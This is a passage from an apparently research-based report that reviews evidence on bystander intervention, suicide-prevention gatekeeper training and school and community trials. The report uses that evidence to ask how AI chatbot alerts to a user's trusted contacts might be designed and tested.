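The small gap between one recipient and two could easily be chance, but the drop for the longer lists is unlikely to be. Blair and colleagues did not test three, four or five recipients, the numbers most relevant to a circle of friends and relatives. Among people who replied, they found that the length of the list made no detectable difference to how much help each person gave.

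Other results are mixed. In an earlier experiment by Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam, people who were the only recipient of an emailed question were more likely to answer, and gave more helpful answers, than people who saw four other addressees. But a team that included two of Blair's co-authors found no effect from the number of addressees when the email asked people to fill in a survey. They suspected that everyone assumed a survey had gone to many people anyway.

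In *Group size and personalization's effect on Facebook message response rates*, Fatkin and Lansdown (2017) had 176 people send a Facebook message to one, three, six or nine friends, asking them to complete a survey. The study comes closest to an alert in one respect, because the messages went between friends. Greeting friends by name brought in more responses, while the number of recipients had no clear effect. Because the request was to complete a survey, not to help someone at risk, the second result is weak evidence that friends feel equally responsible however many others know. The benefit of using a name is more likely to apply to alerts. An alert can easily begin with the recipient's name and the friend's name, which should make it look less like a mass mailing.

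### Friends compared with strangers

Most of these experiments involved strangers, and the bond between friends may matter more than the number of people who know about the emergency. In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 764 bystanders to 81 violent incidents filmed in Copenhagen. As in the laboratory, each bystander was less likely to step in when more people were present. But the odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for bystanders who knew someone in the conflict.

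The true figure may be lower, because the researchers judged from the footage and police files who knew whom, and seeing a person help may have made them more inclined to assume a friendship. Liebst and colleagues also suggest that some of the apparent reluctance in larger crowds reflects a lack of need rather than apathy, since about three people are usually enough to calm a fight.

Online bystanders also felt more responsible for defending a victim they were close to, according to studies covered in *Factors influencing negative cyber-bystander behavior*, a review of how people respond to online abuse. A contact chosen by the user should therefore be much readier to act than a student listening to a stranger over an intercom.

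People who intervene do not always help. In Copenhagen, people who knew someone in the conflict were more likely to calm it, but also more likely to join in the fighting. *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), by Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, cites a survey in which crime victims judged that bystanders had helped in about a third of cases, done harm in about a tenth, and made no difference in half. An alerted parent is unlikely to become violent, but fear and anger could make their first conversation with the person at risk go worse than a stranger's would have.

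### Training bystanders

If people get stuck at particular steps, training might help. Universities have tried this with courses that teach students to intervene when they see a risk of sexual assault. The most useful summary, *Effects of Bystander Programs on the Prevention of Sexual Assault among Adolescents and College Students* (2019) by Heather Kettrey, Robert Marx and Emily Tanner-Smith, reviewed 27 studies, most of them randomised trials. Trained students were more willing to intervene than untrained students and reported doing so more often. But the increase in reported intervention had faded by six months, and the courses had no detectable effect on whether participants committed assaults themselves.

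The result on behaviour is encouraging because people often intend to help but do not. However, it relies on participants' own accounts, and a course that teaches students to value intervening may also make them quicker to remember or report it. The fading is a particular problem for alerts because a trusted contact may accept an invitation in January and receive no alert until November. Advice that arrives with the alert may therefore be more useful than advice given at enrolment. Gatekeeper courses, which teach people to ask about suicide, are closer to what an alert recipient has to do.

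Some of the researchers who study camera footage think bystander training has the wrong aim. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* argues that persuading people to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies, and that the footage can be used to redesign the courses. Liebst and colleagues also recommend advising bystanders on how to intervene safely and effectively, because so many already intervene. This makes sense for a street fight, where anyone can see that something is wrong. Someone who receives an AI alert is more likely to need persuasion as well as advice, because they can't see the danger and the right response is less obvious than pulling two people apart.

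### Predictions for alerts

Alerting only one person makes the responsibility clearly theirs, but that person may be asleep. The results of the email experiment favour alerting two people. If each had a 33% chance of replying and decided independently, the chance of at least one reply would be about 55%, compared with 38% for a single recipient. With 15 recipients at 14% each, it would be about 90%, but few people in crisis would want 15 others to know.

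Two relatives may not decide independently, though. Each may assume that the other has already called, perhaps because the other lives nearer or gets on better with the person. A company could avoid this by alerting one contact first, then alerting a second only if the first does not respond, and telling the second contact that this has happened. The second contact would then have no reason to assume that someone else was helping. Waiting for the first contact to respond could delay help, which could matter a great deal if the danger is immediate, so alerting both at once would suit the most urgent cases better.

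A study cited in *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* gives another reason not to rely on one person. Participants imagined witnessing harassment, and those who imagined being the only bystander more often answered that they would freeze or not know what to do. A recipient who can call another contact can discuss what to do, even if only one of them talks to the person at risk.

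When several people get an alert, they need a way to see who is acting. The students on the intercom could each suppose that another listener had already fetched help. A button marked "I'm contacting her now" would remove that excuse if the other recipients could see that someone had pressed it. Blair and colleagues similarly suggest that sharing replies to group emails and thanking contributors publicly may encourage people to respond. But if nobody presses the button, each recipient may take the silence as a sign that the others are not worried, as in the smoke-filled room. The app should make clear that no response means nobody has acted. It should also ask later whether the conversation took place, because the others may stop worrying once one person presses the button.

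Even when an alert goes to only one person, the company that sent it also knows about the emergency. The company knew first, employs trained reviewers and may seem far better placed to help, so the recipient could reasonably assume that it has already called someone. The seizure experiment offers slight evidence that people will still act in this situation. Five of the students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards, and all five still reported the seizure. However, five people are too few to settle the question, and they only had to walk down a corridor and tell an assistant.

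A better-supported remedy comes from experiments by the psychologist Leonard Bickman in the early 1970s, which Blair and colleagues summarise. The presence of other bystanders did not discourage people from helping when they knew the others could not help. An alert could apply this by saying, "We have not told anyone else, and we have not called emergency services." OpenAI's sample message does the opposite by describing the recipient as part of a "broader support network". OpenAI could still assure the recipient that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, while telling them that they are the only person it has alerted.

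Witnesses in laboratory studies heard the emergency as it happened, but the recipient of an alert might not find it until eight hours later. Blair and colleagues cite research in which people who reached the scene of an accident late felt less responsible for helping, and they suspect that people respond to old emails in the same way. The recipient may also assume that the crisis has passed or that someone else has stepped in. Stating when the conversation took place would be more honest than saying "recently", but it could strengthen that assumption unless the alert also made clear that getting in touch late is still worthwhile.

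Darley and Latané distinguished between intervening directly, as when a bystander breaks up a fight, and reporting an emergency to someone qualified to deal with it. They thought anyone could report an emergency without special skill. The recipient of an alert is asked to intervene directly, but may never have talked about suicide with anyone. A recipient who feels unable to start that conversation could still call a crisis line and ask a counsellor what to say. Including the line's number in the alert, and explaining that worried friends can use it too, would give that recipient an easier way to begin.

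## Gatekeeper training: what it changes in the people trained

For decades, courses have prepared people without clinical training to talk about suicide. The best known is QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which the American psychologist Paul Quinnett introduced in 1995 and modelled on bystander CPR. By 2017 his organisation, the QPR Institute, counted more than 2.5 million trained gatekeepers. Someone who has taken such a course should be better prepared for an alert than a friend who has only read a web page, provided that the course changes what people do and not just how they feel.

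### What a QPR course teaches

The standard course lasts one to two hours, in person or online. NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in a US government register of prevention programmes, describes what it covers. The instructor begins with statistics and common myths, such as the belief that people who talk about suicide never act on it, then teaches the warning signs and the three skills QPR is named after (question, persuade, refer). Trainees watch a short video of people who have experienced suicide in their families, schools or neighbourhoods. They also practise with a scripted dialogue and take home a booklet and a wallet card with local sources of help.

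The "question" step means asking the person directly about suicide. The course teaches that asking may lower the risk, though many people fear it could plant the idea. A gatekeeper might say, "You've seemed worn down for weeks. Are you thinking about suicide?" A gatekeeper could also start more gently with "Do you ever wish you could go to sleep and not wake up?" and then ask the direct question. "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" is a poor question because it invites a no.

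Persuading means getting the person to accept help, which usually takes a lot of listening first. The request can be small, such as "Will you let me help you find someone to talk to?" or "Would you come with me to see a doctor tomorrow?" Referring means connecting the person to that help. A gatekeeper can pass on a phone number, make the call with the person, or go along to the appointment. The QPR Institute also wants gatekeepers to put anything dangerous out of reach.

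Researchers can score these skills by watching people use them. In one method that NREPP describes, the trainee talks for five to ten minutes with an actor playing a distressed young person, who gives increasingly clear signs of being at risk. A rater then watches a video of the conversation and awards up to three points each for listening, asking clarifying questions, asking directly about suicide, persuading and referring. This takes time and money, so most studies rely on questionnaires about what trainees know, how confident they feel and what they remember doing.

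### The gap between intention and behaviour

Training makes people more willing to step in. *The Effects of Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training on Behavioral Intention and Intervention* (Spafford et al., 2024) combined 43 studies of 21,720 people. Their intention to step in rose by 1.03 standardised units over a course and was still 0.78 above its starting level at short-term follow-up. What people reported doing changed much less, by 0.33 at short-term follow-up and 0.22 at long-term follow-up.

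If the scores followed a bell curve, the average trainee would finish the course with a stronger intention to step in than about 85% of trainees had at the start. The average trainee's later behaviour score would be higher than only about 63% of trainees' scores before the course, and that figure would fall to about 59% at long-term follow-up.

This gap fits poorly with the theory behind the courses. Spafford's 2023 dissertation of the same title explains that training is meant to improve knowledge, attitudes and self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can carry out the task). Those changes should strengthen the intention to step in, which should lead to more asking and referring. The 2024 figures suggest that much of the effect disappears between intention and action.

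However, the figures compare trainees only with their own earlier answers. Spafford and colleagues accepted studies with no untrained comparison group, and when a study had one, they used only the trained group's results. Any change could therefore have come from the course or from something else that happened in the meantime, such as a suicide in the community or a public campaign. People who have just spent two hours learning why they should ask about suicide may also overstate their willingness to ask, or remember more of their later conversations. Spafford and colleagues considered the studies too weak to support firm conclusions.

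The studies can also understate how much training changes behaviour, because trainees can ask about suicide only if they meet someone who might be at risk, and many do not. In an invented example, 10 of 100 trainees meet such a person within six months. Two of those 10 would have asked about suicide without the course, and six ask after taking it. The number who ask has tripled among trainees with a reason to ask, but across all 100 trainees it has risen only from 2% to 6%, a standardised effect of about 0.2. Recipients of an alert nearly always have a reason to ask, so the rise from two in 10 to six in 10 is the relevant figure for them.

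Lack of opportunity is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* (Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues, 2023) studied 427 people who took one-day courses, many of them nurses, psychologists and social workers who probably met people at risk quite often. Six months later, their belief that they could do the job had risen by 0.72 standardised units. But asking about suicide in response to warning signs had risen by only 0.16, and asking depressed people about it by 0.13, which could be chance. The researchers could match only 91 people's answers at six months to their earlier ones.

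A few studies found a closer link between confidence and behaviour. In *Brief gatekeeper training for suicide prevention in an ethnic minority population*, a controlled study, trained people's scores for gatekeeper behaviour rose by about half a point more than untrained people's on a five-point scale, and their self-efficacy rose by about the same amount. *The need for a culturally-tailored gatekeeper training intervention program in preventing suicide*, a review of courses for Indigenous peoples, covers an Australian study that followed 40 people for two years. Fifteen had helped someone at risk, and confidence and intention to help were linked to having done so. Because this was people's confidence before the workshop, the link suggests that confident people help more, but it isn't evidence that raising confidence leads people to help.

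According to Spafford, Mo and colleagues reported in a 2018 review of school courses that training had a negative effect on asking about suicide and no effect on referrals.

### What randomised trials show

Randomised trials provide a comparison group by assigning people at random to take the course or not. *Gatekeeper training for suicide prevention* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 such trials. Shortly after the course, trained people scored 0.72 standardised units higher than the comparison groups on knowledge about suicide and 0.73 higher on self-efficacy. The knowledge advantage was 0.64 one to five months after the course, but only 0.25 after more than five months.

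Training probably increases knowledge, but perhaps by much less than the published average effect of 0.72. Studies with disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Liu and colleagues applied a standard correction that estimates the missing studies from any lopsidedness in the published ones. The effect fell to 0.13, with a margin of error that included zero. However, this correction can be unreliable when trials differ as much as these did, and a separate test found no significant sign of missing studies.

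The average also mixes different kinds of comparison. In at least one trial, both groups took QPR, and only one also practised by role-play. Including such a trial would tend to make training look less effective than it is.

Online courses did at least as well as in-person ones, raising self-efficacy by 1.02 compared with an uncertain 0.53. A company could therefore probably raise trusted contacts' confidence by training them online. It is less clear whether this would change what they do, because the main results of Liu and colleagues concern knowledge, self-efficacy and feeling prepared. *The long-term efficacy of suicide prevention gatekeeper training*, an earlier review that covered later behaviour, found that gains in knowledge and self-efficacy lasted best, while the effects on intention and behaviour were weak.

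### Who changed in 32 American schools

The best evidence on which trainees change their behaviour comes from a trial in Cobb County, Georgia, published in 2008. *How Do School Staff Benefit from Gatekeeper Training in Suicide Prevention?*, a presentation by Wyman, Brown and colleagues, describes two rival models of how training might work. In the surveillance model, students at risk show warning signs, so any adult who learns the signs will find more of these students, and schools should train as many adults as possible. In the communication model, which the presentation calls "engagement", many students hide their distress, so training mainly helps adults whom students already talk to.

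A student survey gave some reason to doubt the surveillance model. Only 18% of students who had attempted suicide said they would talk to a school counsellor if life overwhelmed them, compared with 38% of other students. The district had a suicide prevention plan from 1987, but its roughly 200 crisis referrals a year amounted to only about 5% of the number of students who reported attempts.

Wyman and colleagues randomly assigned 16 of 32 secondary schools to receive a 90-minute QPR course first and the other 16 to wait. They enrolled a random sample of 342 staff, mostly teachers, and analysed results for 249 of them about a year later.

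| Outcome after one year | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Belief that they could carry out the gatekeeper role | 1.22 |
| Own rating of their knowledge about suicide prevention | 1.06 |
| Score on a knowledge test | 0.46 |
| Asking students about suicide | 0.23 |
| Other gatekeeper behaviour, such as immediate referral | 0.23 |
| Asking students about distress | No effect found |

Staff came to rate their knowledge much more highly than their test scores justified. More than three-quarters had not asked a student about suicide in any of the periods surveyed, and according to Wyman and colleagues, 87% did not benefit from the training by this measure. The increase in asking was concentrated among staff who had asked students about suicide or distress before the course. Teachers who had these closer relationships with students asked about suicide more often afterwards, as did administrators.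 Support staff's attitudes improved, but their behaviour did not change.

Asking students about distress and being someone students confided in predicted which staff referred students to help a year later, while gains in knowledge and attitudes did not. These results favour the communication model. However, they come from staff's own reports in a district that already took suicide prevention seriously, and the trial was not designed to test whether suicides fell.

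In the German study *Evaluation of a Suicide Prevention Program Encompassing Both Student and Teacher Training*, Bockhoff, Ellermeier and Bruder (2022) tested a course focused on practical and communication skills in 12 secondary schools. Trained staff became better at counselling students and had more conversations with those in need. However, the researchers assigned schools to groups in turn rather than at random, and the conversations did not necessarily include a question about suicide.

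### Two online courses compared

School staff take these courses as part of their job. In *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025) instead recruited members of the public, mainly through social media and community organisations. They randomly assigned 524 Australian adults to online QPR or to Recognise and Respond, a new course with Australian case studies and local sources of help. Each course took 60 to 90 minutes.

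Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups. On a scale from 6 to 30, it went from 20.2 to 24.6 with the new course and from 20.7 to 25.1 with QPR, and three months later it was no lower. Chakouch and colleagues concluded that the new course was as effective as QPR at improving confidence. They had decided in advance to count the new course as no worse if it fell up to five points short of QPR. That margin is generous, since QPR itself raised confidence by only 4.3 points, but the actual difference was about half a point, so the conclusion still seems sound.

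The trial had no untrained group and did not measure whether anyone later asked a person about suicide. It did test a skill closer to what an alert recipient needs, by having participants read statements by people with suicidal thoughts and rate how appropriate various replies would be. Their scores rose from 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10 with Recognise and Respond, and from 7.8 to 8.1 with QPR. Both groups therefore started with a fairly good idea of which replies were appropriate, and a course of more than an hour improved it only a little. QPR improved attitudes towards suicide prevention more than Recognise and Respond did.

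Many participants already knew a lot about suicide. About 43% had had suicidal thoughts, 42% had cared for someone who was suicidal or had attempted suicide, and 29% had taken an earlier course. A typical trusted contact may well know less and so could have more to learn.

### A one-hour course open to anyone

The Dutch suicide prevention foundation 113 offers a free online course called VraagMaar, or "Just Ask", for people in contact with 12- to 25-year-olds. It has three short lessons, on recognising suicidal thoughts, asking about them and finding help. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (Von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,182 people who took it.

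Only 1,142 of the participants were relatives, friends or other private individuals, the people most likely to receive an alert from a chatbot. The rest mostly worked or were training in health care and education. Among private individuals, 39.6% dropped out before the questionnaire at the end of the course, compared with 14.6% of the others. The private individuals had sought out the course themselves, and more than half were relatives of a young person who had, or might have, suicidal thoughts. A company that asked every trusted contact to take an hour of training could expect many of them not to finish.

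Those who finished said they had benefited a great deal. On a scale from 4 to 20, private individuals' ratings of their knowledge rose from 9.9 to 15.8, and of their confidence from 10.7 to 14.8. This brought them almost level with the professionals, who had started higher. Relatives had started with the lowest scores.

Only 913 people answered the follow-up questionnaire three months later, 88% fewer than had completed the one at the end of the course. Of these, 362 had talked with a young person about suicide and 245 had helped one find support. The analysis grouped people who had met nobody at risk with those who had met someone and done nothing, so it is unclear how many had failed to act. Private individuals had about 1.75 times the odds of having talked with a young person about suicide. Many of them had probably taken the course because they were worried about a particular person,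 as von Spreckelsen and colleagues suggest.

Neither knowledge nor confidence at the end of the course predicted who went on to act. People who took further training had 1.79 times the odds of having talked to a young person and 1.56 times the odds of having helped one find support. This could mean that a one-hour course is not enough, or equally that people facing a real case looked for more training. People who had acted were slightly more confident at the three-month follow-up, perhaps because the conversation had given them confidence.

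In written answers, 239 participants described how the conversations had gone. Most were professionals, and many were pleased with how they had applied the training. About 16% mentioned feeling calmer or more at ease, and one wrote of being less afraid of doing it "wrong". But 13% reported resistance, often from young people who did not want their parents to know. Another 13% had trouble using the skills, particularly after a suicide attempt or when suicidal thoughts persisted. About 30% described problems getting help, such as long waiting lists or uncertainty about what kind of help the person needed. Some also struggled with feeling responsible.

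Another 63 people explained why they had not acted, often saying that the young person already had support, that someone else had stepped in, or that the young person did not want to talk. Some of these were probably good reasons, but a bystander who assumes that others are helping would also say that someone else had stepped in.

### Role-play, refreshers and simulated conversations

Gatekeeper training may prepare people better if they also practise the conversation by role-play. In a randomised trial by Wendi Cross and colleagues, 147 school staff and parents took QPR, and about half of them also did role-play. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers’ cognitions and behaviours*, a review, reports that this added only 25 minutes. Researchers then scored each participant's conversation with an actor. According to NREPP's summary, those who had practised did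 better overall, and specifically at listening and clarifying. The summary does not report a separate advantage in asking directly about suicide, persuading or referring.

Three months later, skills had declined in both groups, including asking about suicide and referring the person for help. Yet the parents and the staff without clinical roles were still as confident as they had been just after the course. A contact could therefore still feel ready months after training but handle the conversation less well. The finding also makes studies that measure only confidence weaker evidence of lasting skill.

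Refreshers might help, but there is little evidence that they do. In the Georgia trial, half of the trained staff took one, and the results do not show what it added. *Key Components and Barriers in Web-Based Suicide Prevention Gatekeeper Training* (2026), a review of 59 articles, lists booster sessions, practice exercises and simulations among the main features of online courses. Other researchers had used or recommended these features, but the review did not test whether courses with them worked better. The courses lasted from 20 minutes to 32 hours, and few were meant for parents or other carers.

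Several of the articles are about Kognito, a set of programs in which trainees practise with simulated people. Spafford and colleagues excluded Kognito from their meta-analysis because it covers psychological distress more generally, so their figures on behaviour do not apply to it.

A chatbot could make simulated practice more realistic by playing a friend who denies everything, changes the subject or gets angry. People could use it when they agree to be a contact, and again when an alert arrives. But a simulated friend who opens up too easily would prepare them poorly for a real one. A good test would be to score people's conversations with a human actor after the simulated practice and again some months later, as Cross and colleagues did with role-play.

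### How much of this applies to alerts

Quinnett designed QPR mainly so that people at risk would be noticed. In the QPR Institute's account of the method, he wrote that "surveillance is key", and he wanted at least one in four adults trained so that somebody close to each person at risk would recognise the signs. He also drew on Latané and Darley's five steps to helping, and saw failure to recognise warning signs as one of the main obstacles. When an AI system detects the risk and alerts a friend, the friend no longer has to recognise the signs but still has to ask, persuade and refer.

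This is a good argument for giving contacts a shorter course. Someone who has just received an alert could skip the first of the three Dutch lessons, on recognising the signs, and start with the one on asking. The alert also tells the recipient whom to ask, whereas most of the staff in Georgia had to decide for themselves which student, if any, to worry about. The small effects on behaviour in the training studies might therefore understate what the same skills would achieve after an alert. But those studies tested whole courses, so they don't show whether the lessons on asking and referring would work as well alone.

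Recipients still need to know something about warning signs, because the alert may be mistaken and the person may deny that anything is wrong. A friend who knows the signs can judge a denial better and notice if the danger returns weeks later without another alert.

A trained gatekeeper usually starts the conversation with something they have seen or heard themselves, such as a friend giving away possessions, whereas the recipient of an alert has to bring up something the person told a chatbot. Rehearsing a sentence such as "I got a message from ChatGPT saying you'd talked about suicide, and I wanted to hear how you are" would help recipients prepare, but a standard gatekeeper course has no reason to include it.

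The recipient's relationship with the person at risk probably matters too. In Georgia, the people who changed their behaviour were mostly those who already had such conversations with students. A contact the user has chosen is likely to have such conversations with them already, but a parent may not. Parents might benefit more from learning how to listen than from another list of warning signs.

Many of the Dutch helpers ran into trouble with persuading and referring, which suggests that training should spend much of its time on those steps. One helper had a student who refused to let her parents know. The helper offered her a choice between telling her parents and telling a general practitioner, and she chose the practitioner. A course for alert recipients could let them practise responding to such a refusal and plan what to do if the first service they try has a long waiting list.

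## Gatekeeper training: whether people at risk benefit

Gatekeeper training can make teachers more confident, and even lead them to ask more students about suicide, without making any student safer. To learn whether people at risk benefit, researchers have to follow them as well as the trainees, but few have. WSIPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training* (2020), a review by Washington State's public policy institute, is based on a single randomised study.

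### The SEYLE trial in European schools

That study is SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), reported in *School-based suicide prevention programmes* (2015). Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues enrolled 11,110 pupils, typically aged 15, from 168 schools in ten EU countries. They randomly assigned each school to one of three programmes or to a control group that only put up posters.

According to the trial's protocol, *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)*, teachers and other staff in the QPR schools had a two-hour lecture and an hour of role-play. Other schools ran Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), which teaches pupils directly through role-play, talks and a booklet. In the screening schools, health professionals read pupils' questionnaires and invited those with high scores to a clinical assessment. Three months and 12 months later, the researchers asked pupils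 in all the schools whether they had ever attempted suicide.

The table shows new attempts by 12 months. An odds ratio below 1 means attempts were less common than in the control schools. The interval in brackets is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Programme | Pupils reporting a new attempt | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Posters only (control) | 34 (1.51%) | |
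| YAM, taught to pupils | 14 (0.70%) | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85) |
| QPR, taught to staff | about 21 (1.1%) | 0.70 (roughly 0.4 to 1.2) |
| Screening by professionals | about 20 (1.0%) | 0.65 (roughly 0.4 to 1.1) |

The approximate counts and intervals are calculated from the odds ratios that Stephen Wood gave when he assessed the trial for the National Elf Service, a website about mental health research. The calculations don't account for pupils in the same school tending to resemble one another, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

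Pupils in the QPR schools had about 30% lower odds of a new attempt than those in the control schools. The result was not statistically significant because the confidence interval includes no difference, as well as a fall in the odds of more than half and a rise of a fifth. Almost 2,000 QPR pupils were in the 12-month analysis, but the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the number of attempts, and there were only about 55 across the QPR and control schools. By the same rough calculation, five fewer attempts in the QPR schools would have made the result significant, and three more in the YAM schools would have put that programme's success in doubt.

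Wood also objected to the YAM result because Wasserman and colleagues had compared three programmes with the control group at two points in time. Making six comparisons raises the odds that at least one will be significant by chance. The simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.008, and YAM's was 0.014. Two of the researchers, Vladimir Carli and Danuta Wasserman, replied that their model had analysed all four groups together and that they had avoided comparing the programmes with one another to limit this problem. Concluding from SEYLE that teaching pupils works and training teachers does not therefore relies on a comparison the researchers chose not to make.

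The trial's main analysis also excluded pupils who had previously attempted suicide or had reported severe suicidal thoughts in the two weeks before the study began. This made sense for a study of new attempts, but those pupils are the most relevant to an alert, and a trained teacher might help them most.

### How large a trial would have to be

SEYLE was one of the largest trials of its kind, yet Wood noted that it could reliably detect only a halving of attempts. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows why. If *p*₁ is the proportion with the outcome in the control group and *p*₂ the proportion in the programme group, the number of people needed in each group is about

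7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. When an outcome is rare, the difference between the groups is tiny, and dividing by its square makes the required sample very large. The rates below are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Outcome | Rate without the programme | Reduction to detect | People needed per group |
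|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 10 per 100,000 | 20% | about 3.5 million |
| Suicide within a year | 10 per 100,000 | 50% | about 470,000 |
| Attempt within a year, all pupils | 1.5% | 20% | about 23,000 |
| Attempt within a year, all pupils | 1.5% | 50% | about 3,100 |
| Attempt within some months, people flagged by an alert system | 5% | 20% | about 6,700 |

A trial that assigns whole schools to groups needs even more pupils, because 66 pupils in one school provide less information than 66 pupils in different schools. If just 1% of the variation in attempts lay between schools, each group would need about 38,000 pupils instead of 23,000, or some 580 schools. SEYLE had 40 to 45 schools per group. *Enhancing Teacher Gatekeeper Skills for Suicide* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent trial of gatekeeper training for Chinese teachers, which had 4,140 trainees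 but only 84 schools across both groups.

Training may not achieve even a 20% reduction. Suppose that 100 pupils in a group of schools would otherwise attempt suicide in a given year, that training leads staff to reach 10 of them whom they would have missed, and that this prevents five attempts. Many schools would consider that 5% reduction well worth a few hours of training, but a trial would need about 400,000 pupils per group to detect it, and more after allowing for similarities between pupils at the same school. A trial that finds no significant effect can still rule out a large benefit if its confidence interval is narrow enough, but SEYLE's interval for QPR was too wide to do so.

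The last row of the table suggests that alerts would be easier to test. People whose conversations trigger an alert are at much higher risk than the average pupil, so a trial would need far fewer of them. Without withholding any alerts, a company could randomly vary the guidance that recipients get and count how many people at risk reach further help. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in that share would take about 290 people per group.

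### A programme in 116 Indian villages

*Implementation of an integrated community-based suicide prevention programme, Gujarat, India* (Vijayakumar, Pathare and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Mehsana, a rural district of Gujarat in western India. The researchers randomly assigned 124 villages to a three-part programme or to a control group that received leaflets about sources of help. Eight villages refused the programme, leaving 54 with it and 62 without.

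One part was the same YAM course that SEYLE had tested. Another was central storage with lockers, where farming households could keep dangerous products safely. The third was a two-day training course for 436 community health workers on how to recognise, support, refer and follow up people at risk. These workers were not mental health professionals, but they were part of the health system and had more training than a friend who receives an alert.

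In the year after the programme was fully in place, the health workers identified 108 people at risk, or about one for every four workers. Most of these people (88) had attempted suicide before. The workers referred 78 to mental health professionals and followed up with 63 for at least six months, but lost touch with 30.

The trial's main outcome, the combined rate of suicides and attempts, was not significantly lower in villages with the programme (rate ratio 0.89, interval 0.62 to 1.27). There were more attempts in these villages than in the control villages (92 against 81) but fewer suicides (44 against 66). The suicide rate was 30.7 per 100,000 person-years with the programme and 43.6 without it. After adjustment for earlier rates, the rate ratio for suicide was 0.57 (interval 0.32 to 1.02).

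Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the programme reduced suicide deaths. That is too strong, since the interval just includes 1 and they had not designed the trial to detect a difference in deaths alone. Villages with the programme had 44 suicides in the year before it and 44 in the later year, while suicides in the control villages rose from 38 to 66. The apparent benefit therefore comes from the rise in the control villages. Suicide rates were climbing across India, so the programme may well have prevented a real increase, but the 74% rise in the control villages looks partly due to chance.

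Even if the programme did save lives, we can't tell from the trial how much the health workers' training contributed, because every village in the programme group was offered all three parts. If suicides in those villages had risen as steeply as in the control villages, there would have been about 76 deaths instead of 44. The health workers' identification of people at risk could explain the whole difference only if about 32 of the 108 people they identified would have died within the year without their help. That is implausible, even for a group in which most had attempted suicide before.

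Safe storage fits the pattern better, because it could make attempts less likely to be fatal without making them less common. Households used almost 89% of the lockers at least once. But Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that studies of safe storage in Sri Lanka found that it had limited effect, so the lockers are not an obvious explanation either. More complete recording or a greater willingness to seek help could also have raised the number of recorded attempts.

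### Mental health first aid for teachers and parents

Mental Health First Aid is a longer course that covers suicide along with depression, anxiety, psychosis and other problems. It began in Australia in 2000 and teaches members of the public to support someone until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. Researchers have studied its effects on the people meant to receive the help more often than they have for QPR, but they have usually measured general mental health, not suicidal behaviour.

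Jorm, Kitchener and colleagues, in *Mental health first aid training for high school teachers* (2010), compared seven South Australian schools whose teachers took a shortened course of one or two days with seven still waiting for the training. They surveyed 327 teachers and 1,633 pupils. Trained teachers became more confident, but the training did not increase the number of conversations about pupils' mental health problems that teachers or pupils reported. The share of pupils who had talked to staff about such a problem in the past month rose from 5.2% to 6.7% in the schools with trained teachers and from 2.4% to 4.2% in the others. Pupils of trained teachers did receive more information about mental health, mostly through lessons, leaflets and websites.

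The researchers found no significant change in pupils' mental health, although their estimate suggested a benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.51 for serious difficulties and an interval from 0.25 to 1.05. Better individual help from teachers is unlikely to explain this possible benefit, because so few pupils talked to staff. Only about a quarter of pupils would turn to a teacher about a mental health problem, compared with about 80% who would turn to a close relative, and Jorm and colleagues suggested training parents too.

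In *Does Mental Health First Aid training improve the mental health of aid recipients?*, Morgan, Fischer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 384 parents of 12- to 15-year-olds to a 14-hour course in youth mental health first aid or a physical first aid course of similar length. The trial comes closer than most to the situation of a parent who receives an alert. Interviewers questioned parents and teenagers separately, one and two years after the trial began.

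Trained parents knew more, but the researchers detected no improvement in their teenagers' mental health or in the support that troubled teenagers received. When parents described what they had done to help, their answers averaged less than 3 out of 12 points in both the mental health group and the physical first aid group. After one year, 36% of troubled teenagers in the mental health group said their mother had supported them very well, compared with 60% in the physical first aid group. A year later, the figures were 40% and 18%. These percentages come from groups of between 10 and 22 teenagers, so a few different answers could change which group appears better supported.

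Morgan and colleagues wanted to recruit 990 families, but parents struggled to commit to a two-day course, and many who joined later dropped out. The trial shows how hard it is to get busy parents to prepare for a crisis that may never happen. Teenagers with serious difficulties at the start were especially likely to be missing from the later interviews, so the trial leaves open whether the course helps them.

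*Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health* (2023), from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, reviews 21 trials with 22,604 participants. The reviewers could use only three of these trials to estimate the training's effect on other people's mental health after six to 12 months. The odds ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.28). The reviewers judged all three results to be at high risk of bias, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and drew no conclusion about whether the training works. None of the trials measured whether people used more mental health services over that period.

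Supporters of the course objected to how people were interpreting the review. According to Pursuit's *Mental health first aid training works*, doubts about the training could mislead the public about its well-researched benefits and discourage people from learning to help. Those benefits are mainly to trainees' knowledge, attitudes and confidence. An Evidently Cochrane blog post on the review urged researchers to measure mental health instead, and noted that many sensible-sounding interventions had later proved useless or harmful. For someone deciding whether to rely on alerts, the blog post has the better argument, because a recipient's confidence is useful only if the person at risk gets better help.

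### American counties with and without a prevention programme

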